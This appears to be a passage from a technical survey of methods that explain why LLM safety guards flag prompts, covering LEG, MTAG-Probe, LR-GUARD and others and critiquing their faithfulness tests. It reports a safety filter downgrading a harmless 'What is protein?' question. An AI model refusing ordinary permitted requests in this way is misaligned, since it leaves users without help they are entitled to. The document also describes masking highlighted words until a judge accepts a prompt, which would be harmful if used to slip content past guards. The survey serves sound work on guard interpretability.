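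*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that doesn't use gradients. It estimates how parts of a reasoning text affect later parts by running the model on altered versions, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of parts. AttriCoT was more faithful than the alternatives in tests on five datasets and four reasoning models. For guards, the more direct test is to delete a sentence from the prompt and let the guard reason again, but this can be slow. ARBITER takes nearly ten seconds per prompt when it handles one at a time, so testing five sentences would take about 50 seconds.

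### "What is protein?"

Guards also receive texts that are too short for sentence highlighting. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how its writer asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic language model with strict safety filters, "What is protein?" in June 2026. The question triggered a downgrade, which the article treats as a false positive. The same question later received a normal answer.

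A sentence score can't explain this flag, because the question is the only sentence and ranks first under any formula. With integrated gradients and a baseline that replaces only the user's text, the question's score would equal the entire change in the target. That measures the question's effect but doesn't narrow down the reason for the flag.

Scoring individual words would give finer detail, but a high score for "protein" would still not show what the filter had learned about the word. Comparing how the filter treats the question and edited versions of it, such as "What is fibre?", would be more informative. The wording also cannot explain why the outcome changed later, because the question was the same both times.

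### A guard that labels unsafe words

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, February 2026) introduced LEG, a small guard model that classifies a prompt and labels its unsafe words at the same time. A shared network produces a vector for each token. One output layer combines the vectors to classify the prompt, and another classifies each token as safe or unsafe.

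GPT-4o-mini supplied the word labels for training. Islam and Surdeanu asked it why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, regardless of the correct label. They kept a prompt's word labels only if both answers agreed with the correct label, and only for words that appeared in both answers. In their three datasets, between 66% and 86% of the prompts passed this check. They used the rest to train only the verdict.

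The largest LEG model had a word-level F1 between 66 and 80 when trained and tested on the same dataset. SHAP, applied to a similar guard without word labels, scored between 21 and 46. But GPT-4o-mini produced both the training and test labels, so LEG was tested on the kind of label it had learned from. LEG scored between 50 and 66 against one human expert's labels for 50 prompts from each dataset. All these scores measure plausibility, and the comparison didn't include gradient methods.

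Islam and Surdeanu tested faithfulness by masking the words that LEG had labelled unsafe with the most confidence. On one dataset, LEG's F1 for detecting unsafe prompts fell from 88 to 66 with one word masked and to 38 with three. They conclude that the explanations are faithful, but they report no comparison with masking random words. Masking "burn" in "burn his house down" removes much of what makes the text a threat, so a good guard should often change its classification, whether or not it has a layer for labelling words.

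LEG computes its labels and its verdict from the same internal vectors, but it doesn't use the labels to calculate the verdict. If someone retrained only the labelling layer to mark punctuation, every verdict would stay the same.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which calculates its unsafe score from evidence at each token in the text. To find the important words, it masks one word at a time and measures the change in that score, which is a form of occlusion. The paper's test masked and replaced the highlighted words until a judge accepted the prompt. The other guards in the comparison used attention to choose the words, so the test can't show whether LLaDA-Guard's highlights are better than gradient-based ones.

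### Evidence that changes another guard's verdict

MTAG-Probe, the September model from Subramanian and colleagues, also learns to label evidence, but its training labels come from the replacement experiments described above. A message or phrase counted as strong evidence if replacing it lowered the unsafe score by at least 0.40, and as weak evidence if the fall was 0.25 to 0.40. The probe encodes each turn separately, then combines information across turns. It has separate outputs for the conversation, its messages and their tokens.

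The researchers tested the method's highlights on two existing guards, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, using conversations from another dataset. They deleted 15% of the user's words from conversations that each guard had flagged and counted how often the verdict changed to safe.

| Guard | Flagged conversations | MTAG-Probe's top words | Random words | Words from a risk list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 926 | 50.6% | 17.7% | 7.2% |
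| ShieldGemma | 1,029 | 28.7% | 15.2% | 7.0% |

This is much stronger evidence than LEG's masking test because it includes random deletions of the same size. The low figures for the risk list are harder to interpret because, when a conversation contained too few listed words, the method filled the quota by deleting other words in the order they appeared.

In a related test, most of the effect came from choosing the right messages. Deleting the probe's top words reversed 48.4% of its own unsafe verdicts, and moving the deletions to random places within the same messages reversed 44.0%. For these conversations, marking the right message may therefore be nearly as useful as marking the exact phrase.

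MTAG-Probe's highlights do not come from either guard's computation, so they would be the same for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Yet both guards flagged only 255 of the 1,700 conversations that at least one of them flagged. If deleting words reverses a guard's verdict, those words were necessary for that flag, but the probe does not take into account which guard it is explaining when it selects them. It also marked evidence in 42.2% of 587 harmless conversations designed to be difficult, and a moderator who saw only those highlights could easily mistake them for a reason to remove something.

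### Reasoning written after the verdict

LR-GUARD, published in October, replaces ARBITER's written reasoning with 32 special tokens added after the prompt. Eight are for the harmless interpretation, eight for the harmful one, and sixteen for comparing the two. The network processes them all in one pass, then writes the verdict. If someone asks for an explanation, a separate set of trained weights uses the network's stored internal state to reconstruct the reasoning ARBITER would have written.

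Islam and colleagues compared the reconstructed text with ARBITER's and found a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89, where 1 is the maximum. One annotator also checked 100 examples and found that all three parts of the reasoning kept their essential meaning in 72 of them, and that the conclusion agreed with LR-GUARD's verdict in 85. In the other 15, a moderator would have received an explanation that didn't support the decision.

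The special tokens do influence the verdict. The researchers replaced the activations at those tokens with activations from another prompt that the guard had classified correctly. The guard's probability for the original prompt's correct label rose on average when the other prompt shared that label, and generally fell when it had the opposite label. This shows that the activations carry information the verdict depends on, but not that the reconstructed text describes that information accurately. The separate weights learned to imitate ARBITER, and the text they produce never affects the verdict.

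The unsafe phrases in LR-GUARD's summary also come after "Winner: unsafe", so they can't have influenced that first verdict. They matched GPT-4o-mini's labels about as well as LEG's did, which is again evidence of plausibility.

LR-GUARD's design might nevertheless suit gradient saliency better than ARBITER's. Its special tokens are the same for every prompt, and the network carries information from the user's words into them without choosing any words in between. The gradient of the first verdict can therefore pass back through this hidden reasoning to the user's sentences. Islam and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer could by comparing the gradient's ranking of a prompt's sentences with the change in $T$ after deleting each one.
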